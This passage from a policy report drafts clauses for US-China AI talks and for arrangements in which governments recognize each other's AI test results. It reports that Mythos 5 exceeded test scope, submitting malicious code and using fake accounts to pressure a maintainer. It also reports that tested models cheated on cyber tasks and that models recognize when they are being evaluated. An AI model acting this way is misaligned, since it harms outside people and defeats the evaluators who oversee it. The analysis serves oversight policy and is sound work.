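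A workable definition could fit in a paragraph. Each side would alert the other when an AI system under its jurisdiction had caused, or might soon cause, either serious harm in the other country or an event that the other could mistake for an attack. The text would set a deadline in hours and state that an alert is not an admission of fault. Officials could agree on this without a capability threshold.

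### Spying, leaks, delay and chips

American critics worry that China could use technical talks for espionage. Former US officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reply that the talks also give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could make the same argument to their own critics, or take it as a reason to send people who know little. Testing open-weight models in parallel, without staff visits, would reduce the risk of espionage.

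Discussions of testing could also spread dangerous methods. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses each area of research by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. It describes verification mechanisms and shared protocols as suitable for cooperation. A protocol can specify how to count successes and failures without including the techniques that make a model better at hacking.

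Each side suspects the other of using the talks to gain time. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and expected it to tighten controls on Chinese AI anyway. Neither country would gain much from stalling if both kept their own safeguards and tests in place during the talks and set dates for specific results. A joint pause would be more vulnerable to stalling, because a government that had stopped work would fall behind if the other kept working while it negotiated.

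Some advocates want the talks to give both countries more time. The Center for American Progress argues that keeping AI under control requires time above all, and that the United States and China can help create it by "pacing the frontier". They would need an agreed measure of progress to do this, so the proposal implies settling shared definitions first.

Disputes over chips are the hardest to keep out of the talks. Sheehan, McGuire, and MacCarthy and Schonander all want export controls handled separately, and Sheehan would walk away if China offered safety measures only in exchange for chips. But the first exchange took place inside trade talks, and the same two officials led both. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The meeting went ahead, so such disputes don't necessarily stop the talks, though they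 may help explain why the results were so limited.

### When a definition must come first

The more one government will do on the strength of the other's word, the more the two need to define beforehand.

| What the governments want to do | What they must define first | What can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange testing practices | The hazard | The test and the threshold |
| Run a joint test | The hazard, attacker, settings and scoring | The threshold |
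| Accept each other's test data | The same, plus the baseline for uplift and how to check the laboratory | The threshold and what follows from crossing it |
| Warn each other of incidents | The trigger, deadline and contact points | The cause and who is to blame |
| Accept each other's verdicts, or limit AI development together | The threshold, the acceptable risk and the evidence of compliance | Very little |

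Cyberattacks by criminals are a good subject for joint testing before the United States and China agree on definitions, because both sides can see whether an attack on a test network works. Asia Society warns that cyber operations are especially sensitive between the two countries, so the tests should use only flaws that software makers have already fixed.

Asia Society thinks weapons of mass destruction may be the easiest early topic, since neither country wants third parties to acquire them. Joint work on biological risks could begin without a shared threshold, but the governments should agree on a baseline for measuring uplift before either accepts the other's data.

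For loss of control, neither country has a test that would settle whether a model is dangerous, and a negotiated red line would probably be as hard to apply as the IDAIS red lines. Researchers should compare experiments first, while the incident channel covers actual escapes. Neither NIST's draft nor California's law treats manipulation as a hazard, so American officials would have to agree that it is one before a Chinese test result could have any effect.

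The order should be strictest for open-weight releases, because nobody can recall a model if the approval was a mistake. The two governments should agree on a threshold that accounts for the defences in both countries before either relies on the other's approval of such a release.

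## Writing a recognition arrangement that stays valid as models change

In May 2026, the British and Australian AI safety institutes agreed to collaborate on best practice in evaluation and to share research findings, according to UK AISI. Such an agreement lets each side learn from the other's work without having to rely on it. Governments that want to act on each other's results need a stricter agreement, because a test result applies to one model on one date, and the model, the tests and the thresholds all keep changing.

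### Nine clauses in drafting order

The sample wording below is for two governments that accept each other's test data but not each other's verdicts. The numbers are illustrative.

| Clause | Sample wording | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard covered | "This arrangement covers help with cyberattacks by criminals." | Someone citing a cyber result as evidence about biological weapons |
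| Model version | "A result applies only to the model file, tools and safeguards listed in the test report." | A developer using an old result to vouch for a new model |
| Evidence accepted | "The report contains scores, settings, transcripts and the rules for counting refusals and cheating." | Scores that outsiders cannot interpret |
| Tester competence | "The laboratory has experience with this hazard, can contain the model and has no financial interest in its developer." | Weak, unsafe or biased testing |
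| Spot checks | "Each side may read any shared transcript and rerun up to 10% of the tasks." | Mistakes and selective reporting |
| Confidentiality | "A side that withholds material discloses that it has done so and gives a reason." | Leaks of dangerous methods, and hidden gaps in the evidence |
| Expiry | "Recognition ends six months after the test unless both sides renew it." | Reliance on outdated methods |
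| Suspension | "Either side may suspend recognition for a listed reason. A joint panel reviews the case within 30 days." | Continued reliance on a doubtful result |
| Policy | "Each side decides for itself whether to allow, restrict or forbid a model." | Acceptance of data turning into a duty to approve |

The version clause has to cover safeguards and test conditions as well as the model file. AISI tested Mythos 5's hacking ability without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on general-release models such as Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI also gave the model internet access, which it no longer does by default. AISI's later scores may therefore not be comparable with its earlier ones, even for an unchanged model.

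Transcripts matter because a score doesn't show how a model earned it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks and all five cheated. Cheating can raise a model's score even if it lacks the ability the test is meant to measure. AISI also disclosed that it had misconfigured one test so that no model could solve it. A foreign government that saw only a score of zero on that test could have taken it as evidence that the model was harmless.

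Even an experienced tester can lose control of a test. In nine of AISI's 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that this caused no real-world harm and that the institute has since improved its security and monitoring. The competence clause should therefore cover containment as well as expertise.

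Drafters could borrow provisions on independence and confidentiality from the July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Its outside reviewers must understand how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead, and must not depend entirely on AI companies for income and reputation. Anthropic also discloses each redaction in its public risk reports and aims to give a brief reason.

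Spot checks can be small. If 10% of a laboratory's transcripts contain a serious error, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

An earlier expiry date means more frequent reassessment, but can make each assessment less thorough. Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six for this reason. The drafters should also specify what triggers a suspension, what ends it and who decides. The Future of Life Institute found that AI companies' recent proposals for a conditional pause in development lacked all three.

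### When thresholds move

Recognition can lose its value even if both governments follow its terms, for instance if a developer changes the threshold a result depends on. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

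Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. If it is clearly in the lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

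The meaning of "highly capable" has changed as well. Version 3.0 defined it as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that "progress" meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress was constant or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

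Suppose AI tools kept progress at last year's pace when it would otherwise have fallen to half that pace. The tools doubled the pace compared with a world without them, but the July wording compares it with last year's, so the model has not crossed the threshold. The promises to delay depend on this definition, so when Anthropic revised it, the company also changed the situations in which those promises apply.

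Anthropic's weapons thresholds have also changed. In late 2025, they covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but in version 3.0 they cover only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons again in May. Five versions of the policy took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute.

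This kind of decay is easiest to detect when a developer publishes a changelog, as Anthropic does. An arrangement should cite a framework by version and date, never "as amended", and require notice of any revision. Writing the test and its settings into the arrangement is safer still. If the developer moves its threshold from 40% to 60%, a recognized score of 41% remains correct, but a recognized verdict that the model crossed the threshold becomes wrong.

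### When tests stop measuring

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. If one model solves 97 of 100 tasks and its successor solves 99, the benchmark cannot show how much stronger the successor is. It can still show that both passed a 50% threshold, but not whether either has reached a higher level that only harder tasks can test.

Two signs of saturation are scores that bunch near the maximum and testers who rely more on judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. The two governments could agree to add harder tasks once any model scores above 90%.

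A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. The Chinese news site Ifeng, citing AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes in one pre-release AISI test. The figure does not measure how often the model changed its behaviour as a result.

Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring the effect of evaluation awareness. A judge linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behavior.

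To check whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, testers could run each task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible. If the model refuses 98% of harmful requests in the first version and 80% in the second, a government should not rely on the 98% figure.

The evidence clause should not let a developer dismiss a bad result because the model thought the situation was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

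### When the model changes after the test

A developer can change a model by training it further, connecting it to new tools or releasing its weights. Further training changes the fingerprint of the model file, so the recognizing government can detect the change if it has access to the fingerprint. A new tool leaves the file unchanged, so the government has to compare the product with the list of tools in the test report.

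Recognition of a test on a hosted service should end when the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then modify the model. Recognition can continue if the laboratory also tested what skilled users could make the model do by fine-tuning it.

Developers should not be the only ones to decide which changes matter. Under its July policy, Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis of a newly released model if it considers the model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A recognition arrangement could require developers to report every change to the model, tools or safeguards and let the testers judge which ones matter.

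A new version can also leave one side without a test of its own. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to American vetting organizations before releasing it in September 2026. AISI had tested Mythos 5, but those results did not cover the new version. Under a recognition arrangement, Britain could have relied on American results for Mythos 5.1 if the Americans had shared them.

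### Would the weakest standard win?

Recognition could lower every country's standards to the level of the weakest. Developers might take their models to the least demanding laboratory, and governments might relax their requirements to keep developers' business. Anthropic sees a similar danger in national regulation and recommends that countries try to harmonize their rules, including standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom.

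A recognition arrangement can set a minimum and leave stricter national rules in force. For example, if the arrangement requires ten attempts at each task, a country that wants fifty can accept those ten, ask for forty more, and keep its own threshold.

This addresses the concern about rules better than the concern that developers will choose which results to submit. Suppose three equally good laboratories each test a model on their own 100 tasks, and its true success rate is 50%. A developer that submits only the lowest score will, by chance, report about 46% on average. To prevent this, developers should register every test with both governments before it starts and report all the results.

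The policy clause gives a strict government the right to refuse a model, but the government may still face political pressure because it has to explain why its citizens cannot use a model that is available abroad. Recognition does not have to erode stricter rules, however. American and European drug regulators kept making separate approval decisions after recognizing each other's inspections.

### A cyber result and an update two months later

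In a hypothetical case, government A's laboratory tests version 1.0 of a model on 200 hacking tasks on 1 March. The model solves 82 of them, or 41%. Government B recognizes the result until 1 September. A requires stronger safeguards at 45% and B at 60%, so neither requires them yet. On 1 May, the developer releases version 1.1, with further training and a new tool for finding software flaws.

1. The developer notifies both governments within the agreed seven days and lists the changes. If it had hidden them, either government could have suspended recognition.
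2. Officials compare version 1.1 with the March report. The fingerprint and the tools differ, so the result covers only version 1.0. The arrangement allows 30 days to decide whether to extend it.
3. They ask whether the changes could affect the hazard. Both could. If the developer had only redesigned the chat window, the governments could have extended recognition without a retest.
4. The laboratory reruns the 200 tasks with the March settings and the new tool. Version 1.1 solves 26 tasks that version 1.0 failed, and fails 8 that version 1.0 solved. Its score is 100 out of 200, or 50%. The rise is 9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation.
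5. The governments apply the agreed limit, a rise of 5 points over the version originally tested. The rise exceeds it, so the March result does not extend to version 1.1, which needs a full test with new tasks. Recognition of the result for version 1.0 continues until 1 September.
6. Each government decides what to do in the meantime. A requires stronger safeguards immediately because 50% is above its threshold. B allows the model to stay on the market.

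The limit has to apply to the total rise since the original test. If officials compared each update only with the one before, five updates of 4 points each would all pass, although together they would add 20 points. The EU code's rule on "similarly safe or safer" models likewise depends on which older model is the reference.

If the score had risen by only 3 points, recognition would have extended to version 1.1, but still only until 1 September. If each update reset the expiry date, a developer could keep a March test valid indefinitely by releasing a small update every few months.
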